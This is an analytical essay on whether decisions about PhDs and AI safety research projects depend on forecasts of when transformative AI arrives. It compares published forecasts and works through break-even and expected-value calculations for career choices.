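# Do Career and Research Choices Need a Probability Distribution over the Arrival of Transformative AI?

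## What the dispute is about and when a choice depends on a date

AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be before artificial intelligence transforms the world, and some people use them in career advice. A doctorate takes several years and a senior post in government can take much longer to reach, so people who hope to influence how advanced AI turns out want to know whether their work will have an effect in time. Some advisers tell them to begin with a probability distribution, which gives the chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, by 2040 and so on. Others answer that nobody has the evidence to estimate those probabilities, and that acting on bad estimates can be worse than having none.

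In December 2021, a reader briefly made the case for distributions in a comment under an essay hostile to them, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay criticised forecasters who infer an arrival date from the computation that brains or evolution perform. The reader replied that having a distribution is "pretty important/decision-relevant" and gave two uses: advising people on whether to go to graduate school, and deciding what sort of research project to undertake. The reader was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, since another participant refers to debating him about the essay. He agreed that the main forecast the essay criticised put AI too late, but he thought the forecast's framework was the best available way to get a distribution.

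The objection, as another participant reconstructed it from Yudkowsky's essay, is that "when?" is a bad question even though everyone would like the true answer. On this view, the evidence needed to answer it will not exist until perhaps two years before the event, and maybe not then, so anyone who produces a distribution today has to infer more from weak analogies than they support. Yudkowsky advised adopting a general policy that works with two years of warning or less. Kokotajlo found that sensible but beside the point, since one can prepare to react quickly and still ask what the probabilities are. Both sides seem to accept that a good distribution would be worth having, but they disagree about whether a poor one is.

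### The event and its date

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress would be a candidate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches humans at most cognitive work, such as the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a programmer. Many writers use the two terms for roughly the same threshold, but a system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best known of the forecasts that Yudkowsky attacked, explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast episode, that she was estimating the cost of training a single model that would transform the world if many copies of it were put to work everywhere. Such a model need not be full AGI. AGI could also exist for some time before it transforms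 anything. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AGI might spread faster than computers did because it could do its own installation work, but that regulation could stretch the delay past three years.

For someone planning a career, the useful date is the deadline by which their work must have had its effect. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) therefore sets its threshold at AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people will argue for years over whether such a vague threshold has been crossed. Ord replied that a more clearly defined event, such as AI being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to the deadline, and that its date would depend on how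 hard the last 1% of jobs are to automate. Ord's choice seems right for planning, though it makes the forecast harder to score afterwards.

A timeline distribution assigns probabilities to the possible arrival dates. Ord's own gives 10% to the next three years, reaches 50% in 2038 (his median date) and leaves 10% for dates more than a century away. People easily take a median as a prediction, and Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution to show how much information that loses. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and most listeners who heard that as "four years" would think of somewhere between three and five. His 80% interval, which leaves 10% at either end, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A commenter under the essay *Enough about AI timelines*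 similarly complains that people plan too much around a median year and would choose better if they planned around the whole spread.

### What "require a distribution" can mean

The claim that a career choice requires a distribution could mean any of these:

1. It requires a rough belief about timing, such as "it could be next year or 25 years from now, and I should be ready for either".
2. It requires a few probabilities for a few periods. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's distribution up by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.
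3. It requires an explicit modelled distribution, in which someone states assumptions about computing power, algorithms and research speed, and calculates a probability for every year.

Much of the dispute comes from people treating the rough belief and the model as one position when they defend or attack either. A person can consistently accept the rough belief and reject the model, as Yudkowsky nearly does. He calls naming particular years harmful, and he declines to turn his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. Yet he concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a median arrival date well before 2050.

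Many choices depend on only a small part of the probability distribution. Suppose a project needs five years and is worthless if transformative AI comes first. Two forecasters who both see a 20% chance of transformative AI in the next five years should make the same decision about the project, even if one has a median of 2038 and the other a median of 2060, because their forecasts for the 2040s don't affect it.

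The choice still requires a rough belief about timing. Someone who starts a five-year project instead of a quick one is acting as if the chance of early arrival is below some level, even if they never write that level down. This commits them to an upper bound on the chance, and a person may have good grounds for an upper bound without having grounds for a full probability distribution.

An explicit model is useful when the options pay off at many different dates, as they do for a funder dividing money among quick and slow projects. It also shows which assumption changes the answer. But even people who build or defend these models adjust the results. In the 2021 exchange, Kokotajlo said that he discarded the biological reference points in Cotra's model and entered his own probabilities for how much computation would be enough. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project,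 which produced AI 2027, set his median for AI that outperforms top experts a year and a half earlier than their model's output because he thought the model was too slow in its final stage. The number such people act on is a judgement informed by a model, which is closer to "a few probabilities for a few periods" than the model's complexity suggests.

### The break-even test

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs in each possible future, each multiplied by that future's probability. Ord works through the example of writing a book, allowing about five years to plan, sell, write and publish it and for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book would be worth 10 units in time and nothing too late, its expected value is 8. Ord had once thought there was no time left for another book, but this calculation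 persuaded him that he had given that argument too much weight.

Whether 8 is enough depends on what else he could do. Let $L$ be the value of the slow project if it finishes in time, $S$ the value of a quick project that pays off in any case, and $p$ the probability that AI arrives before the slow project is done. The slow project is better when

$$(1-p)\,L > S, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{S}{L}.$$

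The right-hand side is the break-even point, the value at which the two options are equally good. It is 50% if the slow project is worth twice as much as the quick one, 80% if the slow project is worth five times as much, and about 9% if it is worth only a tenth more.

A distribution therefore matters to a choice of this kind only if the plausible distributions fall on both sides of the choice's break-even point. Ord and Kokotajlo can serve as the two plausible forecasters if we ignore for now that they define the event slightly differently. For a book begun in 2026 and due to have its effect by 2031, Ord's $p$ is 20%. Kokotajlo's is between 50%, which his distribution reaches in 2030, and 63%, which it reaches in January 2033, when the next presidential term ends.

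If the book is worth three times the alternative, the break-even point is 67%. Both forecasters' probabilities are below that, so both should write. If the book is worth only a tenth more, both probabilities are above the break-even point, and both should take the quick project. In these two cases, their large disagreement about AI doesn't affect the choice. But if the book is worth one and a half times the alternative, the break-even point is 33%, which is between their probabilities, so Ord should write and Kokotajlo should not.

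The same numbers can be used to work out when studying timelines further is worthwhile. The value of information is how much better a choice is expected to be after learning something, and it is zero if nothing learned could change the choice. Suppose someone is undecided between $p = 20\%$ and $p = 60\%$ and gives each an even chance. If the book is worth three times the quick project, they should write it either way, so learning the right figure has no value for this decision. If the book is worth one and a half times as much, they should choose the quick project, which has a value of 1, over the book, which has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$. Learning the right figure would let them write the book if $p$ is 20%, for an expected value of $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, and keep the quick project if $p$ is 60%. The average is 1.1, so the knowledge is worth a tenth of a quick project,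 which might be less than the value of the work they would give up by reading forecasts for a month.

The payoffs are also guesses, and changing them can move the break-even point as much as any forecast moves $p$. Ord points out that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which gives direct work today an extra multiplier. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing late. If the multiplier is 2, a book that looked three times as good as the quick project is only one and a half times as good, and the break-even point drops from 67% to 33% even though the forecast hasn't changed. One commenter under Ord's essay, who gives a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years, concludes that most people should work on early arrival. He relies partly on that probability, but he also thinks that one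 person's work makes more difference if AI comes soon, and that work aimed at an early date remains useful if the date turns out to be late. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a best option is often several times better than the runner-up. No one has counted, so this is an informed guess about the size of $L/S$, and the answer depends heavily on that ratio.

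The result of the test also depends heavily on which dates count as plausible. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the point at which AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, after each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. If all three forecasts are plausible, the break-even point for many choices falls between them. For those choices the date matters, the evidence does not settle it, and the two sides of the 2021 exchange give different advice. One side would average over the forecasts and act on the result, while the other would look for a plan that does not depend on them.

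### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Published forecasts differ in both the event predicted and its expected timing. They also change quickly. According to Ord, within five years the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about 5.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees about AGI, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. People who think AGI is far off are less likely to work in this field or be invited, so the results are better evidence of what the field believes than of when AGI will arrive. In the table, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's rows refer to the same event. Ord repeated his median of 2038 in a July 2026 interview.

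| Forecast | Event | Median date | Conditions and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026, as reported by Ord | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI able to automate fully more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 | 59 respondents; middle half of answers from 2031 to 2036; feasibility, whether or not firms adopt it |
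| Lifland, January 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | January 2035 | Own judgement, earlier than the model's output |
| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

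## Whether to start a PhD: a calculation from 2023

In 2021, Kokotajlo gave two uses for a timeline distribution, one of which was advising people on graduate school. Fifteen months later, Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, took a published distribution and worked out what it implied for the decision to start a PhD. He told readers not to take the odds behind the calculation at face value. Lawsen was an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. He wrote the post quickly, starting from an answer to someone's question, and spoke for himself, though he guessed that his colleagues typically held a similar view.

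### The calculation

Lawsen took his odds from Metaculus, almost certainly from the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), where the combined median was then July 2027. He also read several other probabilities off the curve: a 9% chance that a qualifying system already existed, 25% that one would exist before August 2024, 41% that none would exist until after January 2029, and 11% that none would exist before 2050. The chance of arrival in 2027, the median year, was only 7%.

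He then imagined someone who delays their career by six years, which from early 2023 means starting in about January 2029. For the sake of the calculation he took the odds literally and assumed that any work done after AGI arrives is useless, which he thought very unlikely to be true. If a qualifying system already existed, both choices would be worthless on this assumption, so he left out that 9%. The chance of starting work in time is then

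$$\frac{41}{91} \approx 45\%.$$

A delayed career is therefore worth 45% of one that starts immediately, so the PhD has to multiply the person's later impact by 91/41, or about 2.2, to make up for the delay. This is the break-even test again, with $p = 55\%$.

The 45% is the chance that the person gets to start, which differs slightly from the share of useful working years they keep. Unlike a book, which has its effect once, a career has an effect every year until AGI arrives, so the late part of the distribution matters too. The Metaculus curve had a long tail, and anyone who reached 2029 without AGI could expect a longer wait than they had faced in 2023. Lawsen did not count working years, but a rough count from his figures gives the delayed career between 53% and 60% of the expected years up to 2050, depending on how one fills in the curve between the points he quoted. That lowers the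 break-even multiplier from 2.2 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

### Why Lawsen did not rely on it

Lawsen's first reservation was that no source of forecasts is reliable on this kind of question, and that the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution. That is a reason not to plan around the median, but it does less to settle the PhD question, which depends mostly on the chance that transformative AI arrives within about six years. Flattening the distribution can raise or lower that chance. Lawsen noted that it may put more weight on very early dates, which counts against waiting.

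He put more weight on personal fit. PhDs differ in how much direction and support the supervisor gives, how closely the group works together, how many classes there are and whether the job afterwards needs the degree. He expected these differences to change the value of a PhD far more than any plausible change in the forecast. The evidence for this is mostly impressions. Princeton CITP's *Why PhD experiences are so variable*, for example, describes experiences as tending to be strongly positive or strongly negative, with some people calling the PhD the best time of their lives and others regretting it.

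Lawsen also compared a PhD to an entry-level research job rather than six years out of work, although the first year or two of an American programme can look a lot like more school. He cited Alex Turner's thesis and a recent paper by Collin Burns, then in the second year of his PhD, as research that he thought had some value. Abby Hoskin agreed with the comparison in a reply to an early version of the post on *alex lawsen (previously alexrjl)'s Quick takes*, his page of short notes. She added that in her experience academia pushes people towards projects that journals will publish, and that it is hard to work on the most important questions without a supportive supervisor.

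People who skip the PhD do not start at full output either. Some careers require the degree or nearly do, so people who go straight to work have to take a different path, and they often spend the first couple of years learning the basics.

### A general break-even formula

Lawsen's figure covers one delay and one forecast. The following generalisation does not come from him or any published source. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and let $h$ be the median wait in years. The chance that it has not arrived after $t$ years is then $2^{-t/h}$, which is a half after $h$ years and a quarter after $2h$.

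Someone who starts work now produces one unit of value per year until AGI arrives. Someone who starts a PhD of $d$ years produces a fraction $f$ of a unit per year during the PhD and $M$ units per year afterwards. Let $q = 2^{-d/h}$ be the chance that AGI has not arrived when the PhD ends. Because the yearly chance never changes, a person who gets that far has the same expected wait ahead of them as someone starting today. A share $q$ of the expected useful time therefore falls after the PhD and a share $1-q$ falls during it. The two options are equally good when

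$$f(1-q) + Mq = 1,$$

and solving for $M$ gives the break-even multiplier

$$M = 2^{d/h} - f\left(2^{d/h} - 1\right).$$

Lawsen's odds correspond to a median wait of about 5.2 years. With $d = 6$ and $f = 0$, the formula gives his multiplier of 2.2. The table gives the multiplier a PhD needs in other cases.

| Median wait | Six-year PhD, no output during it | Six-year PhD, half output | Three-year PhD, no output | Three-year PhD, half output |
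|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 years | 2.30 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| 10 years | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 20 years | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

Suppose a person is unsure whether the median wait for transformative AI is 5 years or 20, and expects to work at half output during a six-year PhD. Their choice depends on the forecast only if they expect the PhD to multiply their later output by between 1.12 and 1.65. If they expect it to double their output, they should start under either forecast, whereas a gain of 5% would be too small under both. If they expect to produce nothing useful during the PhD, that range widens to between 1.23 and 2.30.

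The length of the PhD and the median wait enter the formula only as the ratio $d/h$, so halving the length has the same effect as doubling the wait. Six years is about right for people who finish a PhD in the United States. *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme for people who earned a doctorate in 2024. In computer science the median was 5.6 years, almost the same as in 2014. Counted from the start of any graduate study, which can include an earlier master's degree, the medians were 7.3 years across all fields and 7.0 in computer science. Someone heading for policy might take a little longer, since a companion NCSES table, *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, puts the social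 sciences at 6.0 years from the start of the programme and engineering at 5.3.

PhDs can be much shorter in other countries. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay for much the same audience as Lawsen's post, gives a range of three to seven years depending on the country. Someone with a median wait of five years who works at half output during the PhD needs it to multiply their later output by 1.65 if it takes six years, but only by 1.26 if it takes three. For an applicant who can choose between countries, picking a shorter programme may change the answer more than studying forecasts.

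### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a constant yearly chance for convenience, which fits some people's distributions badly. Combined with Ord's 12-year median, it would leave a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than 40 years away, whereas Ord leaves 10% for more than a century. A long tail like his makes a PhD look better than the formula suggests, because more of the expected working years come late. Retirement, which the formula also ignores, has the opposite effect. The formula also assumes that the student finishes the degree.

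Another assumption is that the person who skips the PhD works at full output from the first day. If they spend those $d$ years at a fraction $a$ of full output, because they too are learning, the break-even multiplier becomes

$$M = 1 + (a-f)\left(2^{d/h} - 1\right).$$

With $a = 0.75$ and $f = 0.5$, a six-year PhD needs a multiplier of only 1.32 if the median wait is five years, and 1.06 if it is twenty. If $a$ and $f$ are equal, the PhD involves no loss and timelines don't affect the result. This supports Lawsen's view for people who would do much the same research inside a university as outside it.

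However, $f$ may depend on the forecast. Lawsen pointed out that short timelines are probably correlated with something like today's best systems scaling up to AGI, and that the best systems are harder to work on in academia than in industry. A student's research would then be least useful when time is shortest. If $f$ is 0.5 for a median wait of twenty years but 0.2 for a median wait of five, the range in which the forecast is decisive runs from 1.12 to 2.04.

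Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Lawsen that the 45% figure understates the urgency. The calculation gives equal value to every year of work before arrival and none to work after it. Todd estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10 to 20% a year when the danger arrived. Work on building that community would then be worth 10 to 20% more for each year earlier it was done, and he valued a year of labour now at 3 to 10 times one a decade later. (Ten years of growth at 10 to 20% gives a factor of 2.6 to 6.2, so the top of his range needs faster growth in the early years.) He added that some steps in research must be done in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten.

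The formula can include Todd's point. If the value of a year's work falls by a factor of $1+r$ each year, $2^{d/h}$ becomes $2^{d/h}(1+r)^d$. With $r = 10\%$ and a median wait of twenty years, the multiplier needed for a six-year PhD at half output rises from 1.12 to 1.59. Cutting the median wait to five years without Todd's adjustment has only a slightly larger effect, raising the multiplier from 1.12 to 1.65. With both changes, the multiplier is 2.54.

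Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include this effect, but he had also left out other factors, many of which pointed the other way. Work after AGI is probably worth something, especially if AGI only has to meet Metaculus's definition. Delaying community building moves the same work to a later date, but a PhD mostly replaces a person's most junior years, which are their least productive. People working just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it will look like. Experienced researchers may also become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. Todd agreed there were reasons later work could be worth more.

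They did not agree on a net figure, and it is hard to see how they could have, since $r$ is no easier to estimate than the date of AGI. Todd thought that moving the median forecast from 25 years to 20 would have little effect on the choice, but that how much to invest in long-term skills and credentials could depend heavily on the chance of AGI within ten years.

### Whether fewer people should start PhDs

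Another commenter, Tristan Cook, agreed with Lawsen about point estimates, personal fit and deferring to Metaculus, but denied that these points supported the post's title. He argued that there is, in principle, a best number of people in the community doing PhDs. Most estimates of AGI's arrival had moved earlier in the past few years, so that number had plausibly fallen, which one could describe as a higher bar for personal fit. He worried that the post would push slightly more people into PhDs.

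Lawsen replied that different timelines do not change the expected value of the options very much, that personal fit can change the value of a PhD enormously, and that his conclusion followed from these two claims. He also doubted that a community should begin by deciding what fraction of its members should do what, though he admitted he had not argued for this. Cook rejected the claim that timelines make little difference. He thought an adviser could reasonably say that the choice doesn't depend on timelines as they currently stand, but should then say how the advice would change if timelines changed.

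Judging by the formula, Lawsen and Cook could both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 applicants have multipliers spread evenly between 0.5 and 3, and that all of them would work at half output during a six-year PhD. If the median wait is twenty years, the bar is 1.12 and about 75 of them should start; if it is five years, the bar is 1.65 and about 54 should. The forecast makes no difference for 79 of the 100, as Lawsen maintained, but the number who should start falls by more than a quarter, as Cook maintained. This drop happens without central planning if each applicant uses the higher bar.

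The number of people between the two bars depends on how multipliers are distributed, and neither Lawsen nor his critics had data on that. Comparing researchers with and without PhDs would not provide it, because people who get into good programmes differ from the rest before they start. An applicant can only guess from their own prospects. One commenter had skipped the PhD a few years earlier, partly for the pay. He said that as an independent researcher he had less prestige and had to work harder to learn rigour and publish papers, but he still thought the trade worthwhile because he could choose which skills to learn.

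### How the forecast moved, and how a 2023 entrant has fared

The Metaculus question was still open in late October 2026. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecast at the end of October 2022 as 2028, and later copies of the question show how the median changed after that.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Middle half of the distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
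| October 2022 | 2028 | not given | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| March 2023 | July 2027 | begins August 2024 | Lawsen |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

By late July 2026 the median had reached August 2028, but over the next three months it moved almost a year earlier. It is now within about two months of the date Lawsen quoted, although three and a half years have passed. His figures imply that forecasters in March 2023 saw about a 45% chance of a qualifying system by October 2026, so the question still being open is only weak evidence against their forecast.

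Someone who read the post and began a computer science PhD in the autumn of 2023 would now be a little over halfway through, finishing in the spring of 2029 if they take the median time. If forecasters had updated only on the months that passed without AGI, the chance of it not arriving before January 2029 would have risen from 45% to about 75%. The October 2026 forecast puts about a third of its probability after January 2029, interpolating between the quartiles, and more than a quarter on a qualifying system already existing. Dividing the first figure by the probability that no such system exists yet, as Lawsen did, gives about 45% again. What forecasters have learned about the pace of AI has therefore offset the increase expected from three and a half years without AGI.

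There is a more than one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already exists, which shows how far this question is from the deadline that matters. A single system qualifies by passing a set of tests that include the mathematics section of an exam for American college applicants and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. An AI could pass them all without posing the danger that, as Todd pointed out in 2023, sets the real deadline. Metaculus also has a question with a higher threshold, about the first "general" AI system, and its median in October 2026 was November 2030. The same interpolation gives the entrant roughly a 64% chance of finishing before that system arrives, compared with about 30% for the weaker system.

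It is still unclear whether the entrant chose well. Working at half output throughout the PhD, by spring 2029 they will be 2.8 years of work behind someone who took a research job in 2023 and worked at full output. If the PhD then lets them produce twice as much as that person, they will catch up in early 2032, and if it lets them produce 1.5 times as much, in late 2034. They would still be behind in both cases if AGI arrived in 2030, Kokotajlo's median, but ahead in both if it arrived in 2038, Ord's median.

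The student must now also decide whether to leave. The years already spent don't affect this decision, so the formula applies with $d = 2.5$. If the student does half of a full researcher's work until finishing, and the median wait is the four years implied by the harder Metaculus question, staying is better if finishing multiplies later output by more than 1.27. With a median wait of one year, the multiplier would have to exceed 3.3. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expect a wait about that short for one important milestone. They expect that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. Useful work might continue past that milestone, in which case 3.3 is too high. A student near the end of a PhD is also likely to be doing more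 than half of a full researcher's work, which lowers the required multiplier further.

### Advice to applicants since then

80,000 Hours has moved towards shorter timelines. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI, calling the change a bet that might not pay off and acknowledging that people who expected different timelines might disagree. In a 2026 episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, Todd urges people to take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated within a few years. He works through career plans for three timelines, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades, and offers a plan for moving into AI risk work within months.

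*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises readers who mainly want to build skills or credibility to consider going straight into direct work. According to the essay, credentials matter little in machine learning and AI safety, and a PhD is one of several ways to build a portfolio of good work. In the formula, this means that $M$ is close to 1 for many applicants in those fields. If that is right, they should skip the PhD even if the median wait for transformative AI is twenty years, and the essay's mention of short timelines doesn't strengthen the case.

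The choice is easier to reverse in some directions than in others. *Should you do a PhD*, a guide for applicants, notes that people can generally wait as long as they like before starting, but that some universities reject applicants who already have a doctorate and that someone who drops out may struggle to get a second chance. Lawsen observed that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one if timelines suddenly shorten. But he also noted that someone who learns that timelines are short because AGI has arrived has no time to switch, while someone who learns that they are long can still change plans. This is a reason to act as if timelines were somewhat shorter than one believes.

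Applicants who waited from July 2025 for the forecasts to settle saw the Metaculus median move to a date more than a year later, then most of the way back. They would probably have learned more by checking whether they could get the job they wanted without a PhD, which Lawsen also advised doing before starting one. He thinks that if they can, starting a PhD without checking looks like a mistake. Checking takes a few applications and doesn't require a forecast.

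## Which research to pursue: comparing plans across several dates

The other use Kokotajlo gave for a timeline distribution was deciding what sort of research project to undertake. Unlike the PhD decision, this choice can't be described by a single delay, because the researcher is comparing plans that might each be worth something at several different dates.

In 2023 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed a short method for this in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that scores highest, and the tilde means "roughly". He wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours of thought. The method has four steps:

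1. Write down your probabilities that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each of the three plans would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Work towards the plan with the greatest impact, weighted by your probabilities.

Kidd had noticed newcomers who came to believe that AGI was near and abandoned their other plans for projects that would only be useful if it was. He suspected that many lacked the research experience to make much difference so soon. His method requires a few probabilities for a few dates, much less than a full model. One commenter, who expected AGI within five years, asked why he hadn't chosen 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that his dates were a good default given opinion in the community, and that people could use others.

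### Scoring each plan in every future

The fourth step is ambiguous. A reader could score each plan only in its own future, multiplying the impact the 2042 plan would have if AGI arrived in 2042 by the probability of that date. Or they could estimate what each plan would achieve in all three futures and take the weighted average. Kidd weights impact by credence "in the respective AGI timelines", which fits the first reading slightly better.

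The second reading is correct, because the researcher has to choose before knowing the date and the plan will have some effect whichever date is correct. A monitoring technique developed in a hurry for 2027 may still be useful in 2042. The plan's expected value is the weighted average of its value across all three futures.

Scoring a plan only in its own future keeps just one term of that sum. It also makes the answer depend on how many dates the person writes down. Suppose the 2042 plan is worth 10 in its own future, which has a 30% probability, so it scores 3. If the person splits that future into 2040 and 2044, with 15% each, the score drops to 1.5, although their beliefs are practically the same. This could easily happen, because Kidd invites people to use more dates.

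Kidd does recommend plans that achieve something in all three futures, but only to people who are risk averse. In the full calculation, someone who isn't risk averse also credits these plans for every future in which they help. Risk aversion is a reason to go further and accept a lower expected value in return for a more even spread across the futures. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists minimising regret in this way, when another plan would have more impact, as a mistake.

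### An example with fresh dates

Kidd's dates were 4, 9 and 19 years away when he wrote, which counted from 2026 would be 2030, 2035 and 2045. As an example with invented payoffs, suppose a researcher is choosing between a quick start, which applies existing methods to today's models, and a slow build, which begins with several years of theory.

| Plan | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
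| Quick start | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow build | 1 | 5 | 10 |

With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the quick start is worth $0.3 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 4 = 4.3$ and the slow build is worth $0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.3$. The next table shows the results with different probabilities, then with the original probabilities and one payoff changed.

| Probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2045 | Quick start's payoff in 2030 | Value of quick start | Value of slow build |
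|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 5 | 4.6 | 3.35 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The choice reverses if ten percentage points of probability move from 2045 to 2030, which raises 2030 to 40% and leaves 2035 at 40%. Ord and Kokotajlo differ by more than ten points in the probability they give to the next five years. The choice also reverses if the estimate of what the quick start would achieve by 2030 rises by about two thirds, to about 8.3. A researcher could just as easily be wrong by that much about the value of a project they haven't started.

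The example also shows which part of the forecast the researcher needs. If $p_{2030}$ is the probability of AGI in 2030, and so on for the other dates, the value of the quick start minus that of the slow build is

$$4p_{2030} - p_{2035} - 6p_{2045}.$$

The plans are almost equally good in 2035, so the probability of that date matters mainly because it leaves less for the other two.

### Guesses about one's own impact

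A first-year university student writing in 2026 did a similar calculation for short and medium timelines and got a much more lopsided answer. The student compared a sprint into technical research with staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. The student valued the sprint at 5 if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, and the slower path at 0 if they were short and 50 if they were medium. With even odds, the sprint has an expected value of 3.5 and the slower path 25. The sprint is better only if the chance of short timelines is above about 91%, and the student thought nobody should be that confident about something so uncertain.

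The student concluded that the ratio of the payoffs matters more than the probability, and warned that the numbers were made up. The result depends almost entirely on the value of 50 assigned to the slower path under medium timelines. If that value is 10, the break-even probability falls to 62%, and if it is 5, to 38%. The forecast hardly matters in the original version because the student assumed that the slower path would make later work 25 times as valuable. The student ended by recommending a robust plan, with decisions that are good enough across the range of plausible futures, which is a different rule from the one used in the calculation.

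One reader objected that the people they had seen do memorable work had felt drawn to their field rather than choosing it strategically. The reader thought this attraction makes learning easier and burnout less likely. If so, it makes a plan more valuable at every date, and someone who fills in the table without asking which work they would enjoy could easily get all three columns wrong.

Several commenters under Kidd's post thought that people underestimate the impact they could have if AGI came soon, which is the payoff that reversed the choice in the example above. One said that a few people, generally with a background in machine learning, had made useful contributions within their first year, and that several highly respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. Another often met people who had chosen a PhD because they expected to have almost no impact if timelines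 were short. He thought they were overlooking governance and outreach, where a newcomer might be useful sooner.

These are anecdotes, and successful newcomers are easier to notice than those who spent a year achieving little. But the direction of the error is plausible, since someone who has never tried a quick project has little idea what they could do with one. Kidd warned people not to adjust their timelines to justify the plan they already prefer. They can adjust their payoff estimates at least as easily, and there is no public forecast to compare those with.

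### Changing plans and learning about timing

In Kidd's second step, people work out what they would do if they were certain of the date, so the resulting plan doesn't cover what to do if that date is wrong. He did tell people to revisit their plans often. A commenter suggested building this into the comparison by considering plans that start out suited to the early period and change if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of it.

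This can change which plan to start with. Suppose the researcher in the example begins with the quick start and switches to the slow build if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. They still get 5 in the early future and 4 in the middle one. With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, this sequence is better than starting the slow build now if the delayed slow build is still worth more than about 7.3 in 2045. Starting it now would be worth 10 in that future. The quick start can therefore be the better first step even if it is the worse plan for a whole career. The slow builder may also be able to switch, but only with enough warning to do something useful before AGI arrives.

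Another commenter pointed out that revisiting a plan achieves little if the work gives you no new evidence. Someone who is certain of a date sees no value in learning about timelines, or about how useful they would be in futures they have ruled out. The plans from Kidd's second step therefore leave out one of the main benefits of trying things.

We can use the example to compare the value of different kinds of evidence. Suppose the researcher thinks the first two sets of probabilities in the table are equally likely to be right. Without learning more, they should choose the quick start, which averages 4.45. If they could find out which set was right, they would choose the better plan in each case and average 4.95, so finding out is worth 0.5.

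Now suppose they are sure of the 30/40/30 forecast but think the quick start's early payoff is equally likely to be 5 or 9. Learning the true value is worth only 0.1, because the two plans are so close when the payoff is 9 that choosing the wrong one loses little. If the payoff is equally likely to be 5 or 15, learning it is worth 0.5, the same as learning the right forecast. Uncertainty by a factor of three doesn't seem unusual for a first research project, and a few months of trying the work would reduce it. It is much harder to think of a few months' work that would settle the forecast.

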